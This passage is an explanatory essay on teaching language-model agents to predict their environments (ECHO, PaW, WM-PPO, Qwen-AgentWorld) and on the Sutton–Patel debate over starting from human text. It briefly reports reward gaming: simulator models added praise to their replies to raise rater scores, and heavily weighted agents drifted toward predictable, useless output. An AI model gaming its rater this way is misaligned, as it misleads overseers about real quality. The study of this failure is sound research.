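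An agent can also learn from the environment's responses without predicting them. In *Counterfactual Distillation* (Ge, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the agent reviews an attempt, writes down a lesson, returns to the step where it went wrong and chooses again with the lesson available. The model then learns to make the revised choice without the lesson. The paper reports better results with this method than with Zhang and colleagues' approach.

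Both methods need an environment that can return to an earlier situation, which few live websites can do. Zhang and colleagues' method also needs expert demonstrations. Its trials come from the untrained model, so they don't cover the new situations the agent reaches as it improves.

Meta applied a similar idea to Code World Model (2025), a large model for writing software. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, Meta trained it on records of actions and observations from Python programs and software containers.

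### Adding the terminal's output to the loss

ECHO, the Microsoft method that Shrivastava and colleagues introduced in May 2026, needs no separate stage for prediction. It adds a second term to the loss while the agent practises with GRPO:

L = L_GRPO + λL_env

L_env = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The first term covers the tokens the agent wrote. The second sums over the N tokens the terminal printed in response, and λ sets their weight. The network already computes the probabilities of the terminal's tokens when it processes the record of an attempt, so the extra term requires no further attempts and very little computation. It also lets the model learn from the terminal's output even when all 16 attempts at a task fail.

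The researchers left out the fixed warnings an agent gets when it writes a command in the wrong format. The model memorised these within about 60 training steps and had nothing more to learn from them.

They trained three models on 8,770 terminal tasks, with and without the extra term. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts on TerminalBench-2.0, a public set of 89 harder tasks.

| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | After GRPO | After ECHO |
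|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.57 | 2.70 | 5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on expert demonstrations | 5.62 | 7.64 | 7.87 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.27 | 5.17 | 10.79 |

Success roughly doubled for two of the models, but these percentages are based on few successes. Each model made 445 attempts, five at each task. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 12 successes with GRPO to 23 with ECHO, and the 14-billion-parameter model went from 23 to 48. The model trained on expert demonstrations went from 34 to 35. On three easier sets of tasks, all three models did better with ECHO than with GRPO, by 1.3 to 9.6 points.

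These models are small and far behind the best. *Qwen-AgentWorld* used a 35-billion-parameter model that scored 33 percent on the same benchmark, with a longer time limit, before any special training in prediction. The leading commercial agents score well above that, and nobody has published a test of ECHO on a model in their class.

Shrivastava and colleagues also tested whether the models had become better at predicting terminal output. They used 2,168 attempts by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, so none of the tested models had chosen the commands. On tasks like those in training, the 8-billion-parameter model's average loss per token of terminal output fell from 0.29 to 0.07, which means the typical probability it gave the correct token rose from about 75 to 93 percent. On less familiar tasks, the loss fell from 0.46 to 0.32, and the typical probability rose from about 63 to 73 percent. GRPO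 alone made the agents more successful but barely changed the loss, so they had learned very little about what their commands do.

### What prediction can replace

Expert demonstrations teach an agent both how a terminal responds and which commands are worth trying. ECHO teaches the first without showing the agent any expert's choices, so it can help separate the two effects. Shrivastava and colleagues measured how much the 8-billion-parameter model gained from 15,000 demonstrations followed by GRPO, compared with GRPO alone. ECHO without demonstrations achieved between 89 and 104 percent of that gain on the three easier sets of tasks, and half of it on TerminalBench-2.0. The researchers suggest that the harder tasks also require strategy, such as knowing how to divide up a problem and when to stop, which the model still learns better from an expert.

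The researchers then took their best 8-billion-parameter model, switched off the reward and trained it for another 100 steps on the prediction loss alone. Nothing in this training marked an action as good or bad, so any improvement had to come through the weights that prediction and action share. Success rose by up to 10.0 points on a set of Python scripting tasks, from about 11 percent, and by up to 5.2 points on a set of data-processing and system tasks. On a third set, TBLite, even the best checkpoint scored 3.9 points below the starting model.

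Shrivastava and colleagues suspect that feedback explains the difference. A faulty Python script produces an error message that often points to the line that needs fixing, while many TBLite tasks depend on settings and processes that the terminal doesn't show. On all three sets, the researchers kept only attempts in which every command was valid, because otherwise the model might have learned mainly to predict the errors caused by its own malformed commands.

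Too much weight on prediction also does harm. ECHO worked when this weight, λ, was between 0.01 and 0.05. At 0.1, the agents' success levelled off or fell, and at 0.2 some runs collapsed into attempts with predictable but useless output. Low prediction error is a poor goal by itself because an agent could achieve it by running only commands that print nothing.

### Training on the wrong outcomes

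An agent that improves after learning to predict results may have improved for another reason. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* by training a model to predict incorrect results.

They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, and 20,000 recorded steps from the household tasks in ALFWorld. Another model had chosen the actions. For each step, the model in training received the history and the action, reasoned about the effect and wrote down the observation it expected. It did this eight times per step, and GRPO reinforced the predictions that earned a reward. The researchers varied only the reward:

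- With *true outcomes*, a prediction earned 1 if it was close enough in meaning to what the environment had returned.
- With *mismatched outcomes*, the model had to match an observation from a different step.
- With *coin flips*, each prediction earned 0 or 1 at random.

None of these rewards depended on completing a household task. The researchers then let each model play ALFWorld, giving it 64 attempts per task and a list of permitted actions at every step.

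| Training | Success on a single attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts | Correct predictions | Steps spent repeating earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True outcomes | 37.3% | 83.9% | 57.0% | 3.3% |
| Mismatched outcomes | 34.6% | 83.2% | 27.3% | 2.1% |
| Coin flips | 30.4% | 87.2% | 52.8% | 1.9% |
| None | 11.5% | 56.2% | 45.8% | 24.7% |

With mismatched outcomes, the model was much worse at predicting but kept about nine tenths of the improvement in single-attempt success. It kept almost three quarters of the improvement with coin flips.

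Much of the improvement seems to have come from fixing basic faults. The untrained model wasted 63 percent of its steps on commands that the environment did not carry out, and it spent a quarter of its steps repeating actions in loops. All three kinds of training cut the share of failed commands to below 20 percent and nearly eliminated the loops. The trained models also compared alternative actions more often before choosing one. Che and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models can get better at reasoning even when the rewards contain little or no information about the right answer.

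The small advantage of true over mismatched outcomes may be due to chance. In two further versions, the researchers shuffled the rewards among the eight predictions for each step, so a prediction could receive another's score. Single-attempt success was then 28.4 percent with true outcomes and 31.7 percent with mismatched ones. It was 30.4 percent when coin flips set the rewards. In all three versions, the rewards did not depend on which prediction was better, yet success differed by up to 3.3 points, more than the 2.8 points between true and mismatched outcomes without shuffling. Shuffling lowered success by 8.9 points for the model trained on true outcomes, so rewarding the predictions that matched did seem to help.

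When the researchers removed the list of permitted actions, the model trained on true outcomes did worse than the other trained models. It succeeded in 9.0 percent of single attempts, compared with 14.5 percent for the model trained on mismatched outcomes and 14.3 percent for the one trained on coin flips. The untrained model almost never succeeded. Knowing what an action will do helps an agent little if it often cannot phrase the action correctly, and the model trained on true outcomes had more failed commands than the one trained on mismatched outcomes.

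The audit undermines any claim that rests only on comparing performance before and after such training. It does not test ECHO, which applies a loss to each token the terminal prints, while the audit's main experiments reward whole predictions. ECHO also learns from the agent's own actions and trains the agent to succeed at the same time. The audit's text experiments all used one 7-billion-parameter model, and a different model might respond differently to random rewards. Its results in a second environment, ScienceWorld, add little because no version of the model succeeded in more than 2 percent of single attempts.

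### A control with a different result

*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar control on PaW, a method much closer to ECHO. PaW also adds a prediction loss to GRPO and trains on the agent's own attempts. The table shows success rates for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
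|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| With true outcomes | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| With outcomes shuffled among actions | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| With random tokens as outcomes | 69.8% | 60.8% |

Here the true outcomes accounted for most of the gain. The two studies disagree less than they seem to because they used different baselines. Che and colleagues compared their trained models with an untrained one that could barely play, so almost any training that made it write valid commands could help. Lu, Lin and colleagues' baseline had already been trained using GRPO with a real task reward, which corrected many such faults, and the remaining gain depended on pairing each action with its own result. Shrivastava and colleagues also compared ECHO with GRPO, so general benefits of training are unlikely to explain much of their gain, but training ECHO on shuffled outcomes would test this more directly.

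Che and colleagues cite another study, in which models learned to predict the state of a Rubik's cube. The more accurately a probe could read the cube's state from a model's internal activity, the more the model gained from later GRPO training. This result also suggests that accurate predictions can help, at least in a simple puzzle.

Lu, Lin and colleagues also found that the choice of loss matters. Some of what an environment prints is unpredictable, such as a random product number in a shop. The usual loss, −log p, produces the largest gradients for the tokens the model gives the lowest probability, so much of the training signal comes from such numbers. PaW uses 1 − p instead. For a token with a probability of 0.01, the gradient with respect to the network's score for that token has a size of 0.99 with the usual loss but only about 0.01 with PaW's. PaW also ignores tokens that already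 have a probability above 0.2, and it reduces the weight on prediction as the agent gets better at the task.

When the researchers restored the usual loss, success fell to 68.5 percent on ALFWorld and 57.2 percent on WebShop, below GRPO alone. ECHO improved its agents with the same loss. The loss weights may explain the difference, since PaW's can be as high as 1, while ECHO used 0.05 and already collapsed at 0.2.

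Prediction helped most when rewards were too rare to learn from. With GRPO alone, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters succeeded in only 4.0 percent of WebShop tasks, because it hardly ever earned a reward. With PaW, it succeeded in 62.2 percent. The prediction loss gave the model a training signal until it began to succeed and could learn from the rewards.

### Judging the predicted results

ECHO and PaW train a network to predict results but don't ensure that the network uses those predictions when it chooses an action. Gao and colleagues make prediction part of choosing an action. They train a separate transition model on the agent's own steps. Before each action, the agent proposes four candidates, the transition model predicts the reply to each, and the critic estimates the chance of success from each predicted situation.

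They first tested this on ALFWorld with a fixed agent. The agent succeeded in 66.4 percent of games when the critic was given predicted results, 70.4 percent when it was given the real results, and 56.9 percent without the critic. Text training alone was enough for part of this improvement. The agent reached 61.7 percent when the same language model made the predictions without any training on the environment.

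The trained predictor reproduced the reply exactly in 99.7 percent of cases where the reply followed from what the agent had already seen. It did so in only 26 percent of cases where the reply revealed new objects, such as the contents of a closed cabinet, because it could only guess from what cabinets usually contain.

The agent could also learn from these comparisons. One round of training toward the preferred actions, with no task reward, raised its success rate from 57.1 to 65.3 percent when it acted without the predictor or the critic. The same amount of training toward its own most common proposals left the rate at 56.9 percent, so the extra training steps did not cause the gain.

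Gao and colleagues built this into PPO, the older method with a critic, and called the result WM-PPO. The transition model, critic and policy all keep learning from new attempts. Because the critic is often wrong in close cases, the researchers regularly return to an earlier situation, try a different action and see which attempt succeeds. The critic's comparisons count for more in training when recent ones with a similar margin have proved right. With about the same amount of real interaction as PPO, WM-PPO raised the success rate from 63.5 to 87.5 percent on ALFWorld and from 39.3 to 52.9 percent on ScienceWorld.

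### A language model that plays the environment

A transition model that works well enough could replace the environment during training. *Qwen-AgentWorld*, which the Qwen team published in June 2026, is the largest public attempt to build one for language agents. It simulates terminals, software projects, web search and software tools, as well as Android phones, browsers and desktop computers, whose screens it represents as text. The team drew on more than ten million records of interaction from its own test machines, public logs and earlier agents. It trained two models, with 35 and 397 billion parameters, in three stages:

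1. The models learned to predict environments' replies with the next-token loss. They also read texts on fields such as law, medicine and finance, since simulating a hospital's computer system takes medical knowledge. The loss largely skipped replies that only repeated the action.
2. They learned from 7,094 examples to reason about an action's effects before writing the reply.
3. They practised by reinforcement learning. Another language model rated each predicted reply, and for some replies a program checked whether it was correct.

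In the third stage, the models began adding praise for the result to their simulated replies because this raised their ratings. The team countered this with the program's checks and stricter instructions for the rater.

To test the models, the team built AgentWorldBench from 2,170 real replies that environments had given to five strong AI models. A simulator receives the history and the latest action and has to predict the reply. GPT-5.2 then rates the prediction against the real reply on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness, which gives a score out of 100. Anything the history determines, such as the contents of a file the agent has just written, has to match exactly, while a timestamp only has to be plausible.

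| Simulator | Average score | Terminal | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 47.7 | 46.1 | 26.0 |
| The same model after simulator training | 56.4 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 54.7 | 55.3 | 30.8 |
| The same model after simulator training | 58.7 | 57.7 | 37.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3 | 53.7 | 37.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56.6 | 59.2 | 35.1 |

The two commercial models did about as well as the best specialised simulator, despite having no special training for the task. Ordinary training, which for such models includes much more than human text, evidently teaches them a lot about how computers respond. All the simulators were worst at search, where a reply depends on facts about the web that are in neither the history nor the query.

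The team also ran the third stage on terminal data alone, starting from a model with no simulator training. Its terminal score rose from 32.8 to 47.0. Its search score also rose, from 20.2 to 32.0, although it had not trained on search. The team takes this as evidence that the model gained general knowledge of how environments respond. But the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, so some of them may reflect a quick adjustment to what the rater scored highly.

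### Simulation as preparation for acting

Learning to simulate environments also made a model a better agent. The Qwen team trained a 35-billion-parameter model using only the reinforcement-learning stage, in which the model predicts the environment's replies one at a time and never acts. The team then tested it as an agent without further training. Success rose from 33.3 to 39.6 percent on TerminalBench-2.0 and from 64.5 to 67.9 percent on the software problems of SWE-bench Verified. Scores rose by 9 to 11 points on three benchmarks from areas the simulator training had not covered.

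One of the terminal tasks was to make a mail server deliver messages to a mailing list. The server rejected the list's address. Before training, the model predicted that changing the delivery route would be enough, kept trying variations and ran out of time. After training, it predicted that the server would reject the address before looking up a route, so it added the address to the list of valid recipients and solved the task. In steps where the model stated what it expected to happen, the share of correct predictions rose from 69.9 to 78.3 percent.

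Che and colleagues' audit applies more directly to this experiment than to ECHO, because both the audit and the experiment reward a model for predicting recorded replies, then test it as an agent and compare it with the same model before this training. The Qwen team did not train a version on mismatched replies, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from accurate prediction. However, the team started with a model that was already a capable agent, so it probably had less room for the basic corrections that helped the model in the audit.

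### Practising in a simulated world

The team also trained other agents in the larger simulator. One experiment used about 4,000 invented environments in the style of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that handles email, files and schedules. Training there raised an agent's score from 65.4 to 69.7 on one benchmark of such tasks and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. With a general-purpose Qwen model as the simulator, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8, so the quality of the simulator mattered.

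After the agent first practiced with simulated software tools, its score on Tool Decathlon, a benchmark of tasks across 32 applications, fell from 32.4 to 31.5. The team then gave the simulator detailed instructions for each task, derived from successful runs in real environments. The instructions described the hidden contents of databases, the permissions in force and the errors to introduce. After practice with this simulator, the agent's Tool Decathlon score rose to 36.1, and its score on a second benchmark, MCPMark, rose from 21.5 to 33.8.

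For web search, the team built 1,000 fictional worlds rather than imitating the real internet. Each world was based on a database of invented facts, such as a 2029 ranking of smartphones that don't exist, so an agent had to search and could not answer from memory. After an agent practised in these worlds, its score on WideSearch, a benchmark that uses the real web, rose from 34.0 to 50.3. An agent that practised with a live search engine reached 45.6 over the same 60 training steps.

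Practising on the simulated search engine worked better because its designers made it less helpful than a real one. Its summaries gave only partial answers, so the agent learned to open the full pages. It did this about four times per task, compared with 1.5 times for the agent that practised on the live engine. The comparison shows the value of designing the training environment well, and a modified version of the real search engine might have had the same effect.

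### The objection to synthetic worlds

Javed argues that an agent should build and correct its own simulator, which counts against this approach. An agent that practises in a simulator supplied by someone else cannot discover the simulator's errors, and it learns whatever works there. According to Sutton and Javed's big world hypothesis, any such simulator is also tiny compared with the world it represents.

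The failure with software tools fits this argument. The simulator lacked information about what the databases contained, so its replies were invented, and practice on them was useless or slightly harmful. The remedy was to add records from real environments and instructions based on those records. The Pong agents that trained inside frozen models had failed in a similar way.

The fictional worlds are harder to reconcile with it. Every fact in them was false, yet the agent got better at searching the real web because it had learned to rephrase queries, open pages and compare sources, which works whatever the facts are. A simulator can therefore be wrong about nearly everything and still be useful, provided it is right about the part of the task the agent is meant to learn, and someone has to know in advance which part that is. The Qwen team knew because its benchmarks resembled the exercises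 it had designed. An agent in an unfamiliar workplace would have no such designer, so Javed's point about tasks that will never have a team of engineers applies fully there.

Simulation and real interaction can also be combined, as in WM-PPO. Gao and colleagues' transition model learns from the agent's own steps, predicts the results of actions the agent has not taken, and learns again from the next round of real attempts. This model, built from a language model that had first learned from human text, is close to the simulator Javed wants. But it stops learning when training ends, and the finished agent acts without it.

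## Whether to start from human text or from nothing

All the agents in these experiments started as language models. Patel suggested to Sutton, who disagreed, that it is sensible to imitate people first and then learn from experience. Patel argued that imitation gives a model a *prior*, a set of initial beliefs about reasonable ways to approach a problem. The model then gets some answers right, and experience can improve on those.

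### The argument that text supplies no prior

Sutton's reasoning in Patel's transcript has four steps:

1. A prior is an initial belief about what is true, so there has to be a truth for it to be about.
2. For actions, the truth is which action is right, and that depends on a goal. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward.
3. Text prediction has no such goal. The data show what somebody said, and nothing marks it as the right thing to say.
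4. What a network learns from text therefore can't be prior knowledge of how to act.

Patel objected that predicting the next token is a goal. Sutton answered that it isn't a substantive goal, because a predictor doesn't influence the tokens that arrive.

The third step is largely right, since the next-token loss favours common advice over good advice. But the conclusion follows only if a learner must be able to check a belief when it forms it. A clerk who copies a map of a country she has never visited can check her copy only against the original, but a traveller can still use the copy as a first guess about where the rivers are and correct it along the way. Sutton allows for this in the same answer when he says that people can supply knowledge about the right thing to do in reinforcement learning, because the reward makes it possible to check. Developers usually add a reward after text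 training, and from then on the text can count as a prior under his own definition.

The mathematics of that later training gives "prior" an exact meaning. Developers often penalise a model for drifting away from the version they started with. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives to answer y, r(y) the reward for that answer and β the weight of the penalty. The best possible policy is then

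π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley, in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), point out that this has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Suppose the right answer earns 1, wrong answers earn 0 and β is 0.2. If the starting model gives the right answer 10 percent of the time, the best policy gives it 94 percent of the time. If the starting probability is one in a billion, the best policy raises it only to about one in 7 million.

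### The lesson from 70 years of AI

Sutton (2019) also argued from history. In *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that general methods able to use more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge, because computing keeps getting cheaper. In the recurring pattern he described, researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from people who instead scaled up search or learning.

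His examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Vision researchers replaced hand-designed descriptions of edges and shapes with neural networks.

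Only some of this history bears on human text. The winning speech and vision systems mostly learned from recordings and photographs that people had transcribed or labelled, so they did without human-written rules but still needed human data. The same is true of language models, which have hardly any built-in grammar and an enormous training set. The essay's evidence for learning without human examples comes from games, where programs played against themselves. However, Sutton ends by asking for agents that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a network trained on the internet contains a great deal of what people have discovered.

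Sutton told Sequoia Capital in 2026 that language models are both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They made it possible to use vast amounts of computation, but the internet is finite and the world is much bigger, so he expects their dependence on human knowledge to eventually hold them back.

He also concedes that an agent could in principle start with human knowledge. In the 2019 essay he wrote that using knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other". But he told Patel that starting with human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice, and he speculated that researchers get psychologically locked into the approach. He called the lesson an observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70. He does not want every future machine to start from nothing, either. Once one agent has learned about the world, people can copy it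 and let the copy keep learning, which he thinks will save far more effort than learning from people.

Patel's later essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, borrows Ilya Sutskever's comparison of training text to fossil fuel. The supply is limited, but Patel argues that no civilisation could have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels and fusion plants. He expects that a method needing no initial knowledge will probably win in the end, but doubts that it will produce the first general AI. He suggests that language models might do that instead, and then build successors closer to Sutton's design.

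### Imitation as reinforcement learning one token long

Patel also disputes that imitation and reinforcement learning are different in kind. He describes imitation as reinforcement learning with very short episodes, in which the model guesses one token and gets a reward based on how well it predicted the real one.

A little calculus shows how far this is true. Suppose a network picks a token at random from its own probabilities and earns 1 if it matches the writer's token x, and 0 otherwise. Its average reward is p(x), the probability it gave to x. Reinforcement learning changes the weights in the direction

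∇p(x) = p(x) × ∇log p(x)

while next-token training uses ∇log p(x). For any single example the direction is the same, but the reinforcement-learning step is smaller by a factor of p(x). If the network gave the writer's token a probability of 0.001, the average step is a thousand times smaller, because the network has to hit on the token by chance before it earns anything. Imitation is faster because the data supply the answer.

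Over many examples, next-token training moves the network toward giving each piece of advice as often as people give it, whereas a network rewarded for each match would do best by always giving the most common advice.

In either case the network learns to match the writer, so the comparison does not answer Sutton's objection. Patel accepts this, but he cares more about whether imitation helps a model learn from real results afterwards, and he thinks it obviously does. Developers have used reinforcement learning to train language models that win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and write whole applications, and he argues that nobody could have done this starting from an untrained network.

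### Go without human games

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which received only the rules and began by playing at random. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

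The two programs also differed in design, so the score overstates the harm done by human games. Silver and his co-workers made a closer comparison by training a network with AlphaGo Zero's design to predict human moves. That network predicted them better than the self-taught one, but the self-taught player was stronger within a day of training. Another program, AlphaGo Master, used nearly the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and some hand-designed features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89 games to 11.

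AlphaZero then extended the method to chess and shogi. Sutton told Patel that AlphaZero was an improvement because it used experience and no human knowledge. Patel replied that AlphaGo was superhuman too. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals before AlphaGo Zero appeared, so starting from human data didn't keep it at a human level, though it did leave it weaker than it could have been.

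Go is unusually easy to learn from nothing. The rules limit the program to legal moves, and every game has a winner even when both players move at random, so the program gets a useful result from its first game. It plays against itself, so its opponent improves at the same rate it does.

StarCraft II, a strategy video game, was harder. DeepMind's AlphaStar, another of Silver's projects, began by imitating recorded human games. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) reported that AlphaStar was much weaker without the human data. A beginner who clicks at random in StarCraft rarely finds a strategy that takes hundreds of coordinated steps. Human knowledge helped AlphaStar reach situations where it could learn from winning and losing.

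### Why random text earns no reward

An untrained language model is far less likely to succeed by chance. If it chooses evenly among 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular five-token command is one in 10²⁵. At a billion attempts a second, it would take about 300 million years on average to produce that command once, and the task might require many more commands.

Patel notes that a model rewarded only for the final outcome learns on the order of one bit from an attempt that may be tens of thousands of tokens long. If the chance of success is p, the most it can learn from one pass-or-fail result is

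−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

If an agent succeeds with probability p, a reward that only marks success or failure provides an average of one bit of information when p is one half and 0.011 bits when p is one in a thousand. Training on text can raise p enough for rewards to be informative, but it doesn't always do so. For example, Lu, Lin and colleagues found that a Llama model hardly ever earned a reward in WebShop.

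Developers can train a model on human text and still remove some of the human guidance. DeepSeek's researchers trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning immediately after next-token prediction, without showing it worked examples in between. They suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model would try. Its score on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so the researchers trained the released model, R1, on some demonstrations before reinforcement learning.

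R1-Zero is a small step toward AlphaGo Zero, and it counts against the idea that people who start from human text must become too attached to it to try anything else. But the model could already solve almost one problem in six when training with rewards began. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) went further and had a model invent its own programming exercises, which a computer then checked, but that model had also learned from human text first.

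### New abilities or more reliable ones

If reinforcement learning only picks out answers that a text-trained model could already give, the text limits what the model can learn to solve. Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem and counting the problems it solves at least once. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ of solving it within k attempts.

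An invented example with ten problems shows why the number of attempts matters. Before reinforcement learning, the model has a 5 percent chance of solving each problem in a single attempt. Afterwards, it has a 90 percent chance on six of them and no chance on the other four.

| | Problems solved with one attempt | Solved at least once in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 99% |
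| After reinforcement learning | 54% | 60% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues found this kind of reversal in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt or a few, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems before reinforcement learning than after it. The researchers concluded that the training had mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Training a model to imitate a stronger one, by contrast, extended the range of problems it could solve.

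The result may depend on how long the training lasts and what it covers. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some kinds of problem that the starting model had failed to solve in every attempt. It improved most on the tasks that the starting model had done worst on.

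Yuan, Chen and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). They invented operations on strings of letters and gave them meaningless names so that the model could not rely on text it had already seen. They taught the model each operation separately, then rewarded it for correctly applying two in a row. The model learned to do this and could also apply longer sequences than it had practised. Training by imitation on the same problems did not produce this skill. In this case the model had to know the individual operations before it could learn from rewards to combine them.

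Che and colleagues' 2026 audit gives a reason for caution in the other direction. After practising prediction, their household agents solved many more tasks at least once in 64 attempts, but rewards set by coin flips had at least as large an effect, so the gain may not reflect a new ability.

These experiments used fairly small models and modest amounts of reinforcement learning. The ceiling held in some training runs but others exceeded it, so the experiments don't establish a general limit.

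### The mathematical proofs of 2026

The leading models have since produced mathematics that no person had written. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says that Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's Claude and that it also covers a family of related functions. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the statement and the proof are correct, after checks by several independent programs.

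Earlier that autumn, OpenAI's AI produced a proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, the physics behind the strong nuclear force. In *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, Linford (2026) reported in November that physicists appointed by OpenAI had affirmed the computer-checked version, but the company had not released the 1,147-page written proof.

No training text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so a system that began with human text has gone beyond what that text contained. Sutton once complained to Patel that a language model's correct answers are hard to interpret because nobody knows what information it was trained on, but that objection is weak here.

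He replied to earlier successes by saying that mathematics is "more like standard planning". An agent can compute the consequences of a mathematical step, but it must learn what happens in the physical world. He made the same point when he spoke to Sequoia Capital about proof checkers. He is right that proving theorems this way does not require a learned transition model, so the 2026 proofs are not evidence that training on text produces one.

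But this reply leaves his argument about priors open to objection. Lean can check whether a step is valid but not whether it is worth taking, and a prover that chose among valid steps at random would get nowhere on a hard theorem. In these models, text training and later reinforcement learning both contributed to the judgement of which steps to take, though nobody outside the companies can say in what proportion. The Riemann proof also builds on Mathlib, a library of mathematics that people wrote in Lean, and Rubinstein lists published results that the proof uses. A learner starting from nothing would have had to rediscover all of that mathematics first.

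### Whether children and animals imitate

To support his view, Sutton told Patel that animals learn by prediction and by trial and error, and that imitation is not a basic process of animal learning. He said infants wave their arms and move their eyes without any example to copy. He also said that school came late in human history and that squirrels learn without it. If researchers understood a squirrel, he said, they would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

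Developmental research partly supports him on the youngest infants. In 1977, Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues or opened their mouths. Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 infants repeatedly during their first nine weeks, on a wider range of gestures, and found no reliable imitation (*Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, 2016). Meltzoff and others dispute the study's methods, and the question is still open.

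Imitation is well established by a child's second year. In *Rational imitation in preverbal infants* (2002), Gergely, Bekkering and Király showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. When the adult's hands had been free, 69 percent of the infants later used their own foreheads. When she had been holding a blanket around herself, only 21 percent did, and most of the others used their hands. The infants seem to have copied the odd method mainly when the adult could have used her hands instead.

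Some animals imitate too. A young male zebra finch memorises an adult's song and then practises for weeks until his own song resembles it. Gadagkar and colleagues found in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (2016) that certain dopamine cells became less active when the bird heard his own song distorted and more active when a note came out better than expected. The bird gets his target from the adult's song and learns to produce the sounds by trial and error.

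That example supports the narrow version of Sutton's claim, since nobody can show the finch which muscles to move. But copying a result is still a form of learning from others, and the learner finds out from it what is worth practising. The narrow claim also applies better to robots than to language models. A video of a person tying a knot doesn't include the motor commands a robot would need, but a manual is made of text, which is what a language model produces.

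Patel's main counterexample came from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes many steps, including making the bait, finding the seal and preparing the meat safely, and no one could work them all out alone. Each generation has to copy its elders and perhaps make small improvements.

Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) has an example in which trial and error would mislead the learner. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains compounds that release cyanide. Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid, and leave the solid parts for two days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but it can leave enough poison to cause harm over several years. Someone who tried skipping the other steps would save hours of work, taste no difference and conclude that the steps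 were useless. Any harm would appear too late, and have too many possible causes, for one person to learn from it.

Children's willingness to copy apparently useless actions may therefore be valuable. Horner and Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box, and included some actions that had no effect. When the box was transparent and this was visible, the chimpanzees tended to leave those actions out, but the children kept copying them.

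Sutton accepted Henrich's account when Patel described it, but called cultural learning "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". His view is reasonable in evolutionary terms, since animals learned from consequences long before anyone spoke, but it is much less convincing as a guide to building a machine that can do science. Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave similar tests to two-and-a-half-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, and far better on problems that involved learning from others. At this age, the abilities that set people apart from other apes seem to be largely social.

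Patel later granted that cultural learning isn't next-token prediction, and compared supervised learning to a plane and human cultural learning to a bird. Khurram Javed took a middle position in the interview with Sequoia Capital, saying that agents should learn from human culture, but as part of their own experience. He added that a new way of seeing a subject has to come from the agent's experience, since people don't yet have it. Such an agent could read a manual and then test its claims. Much of the disagreement, then, is about whether agents should read first, in a separate phase, and how much they should read.

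### Ineffable Intelligence

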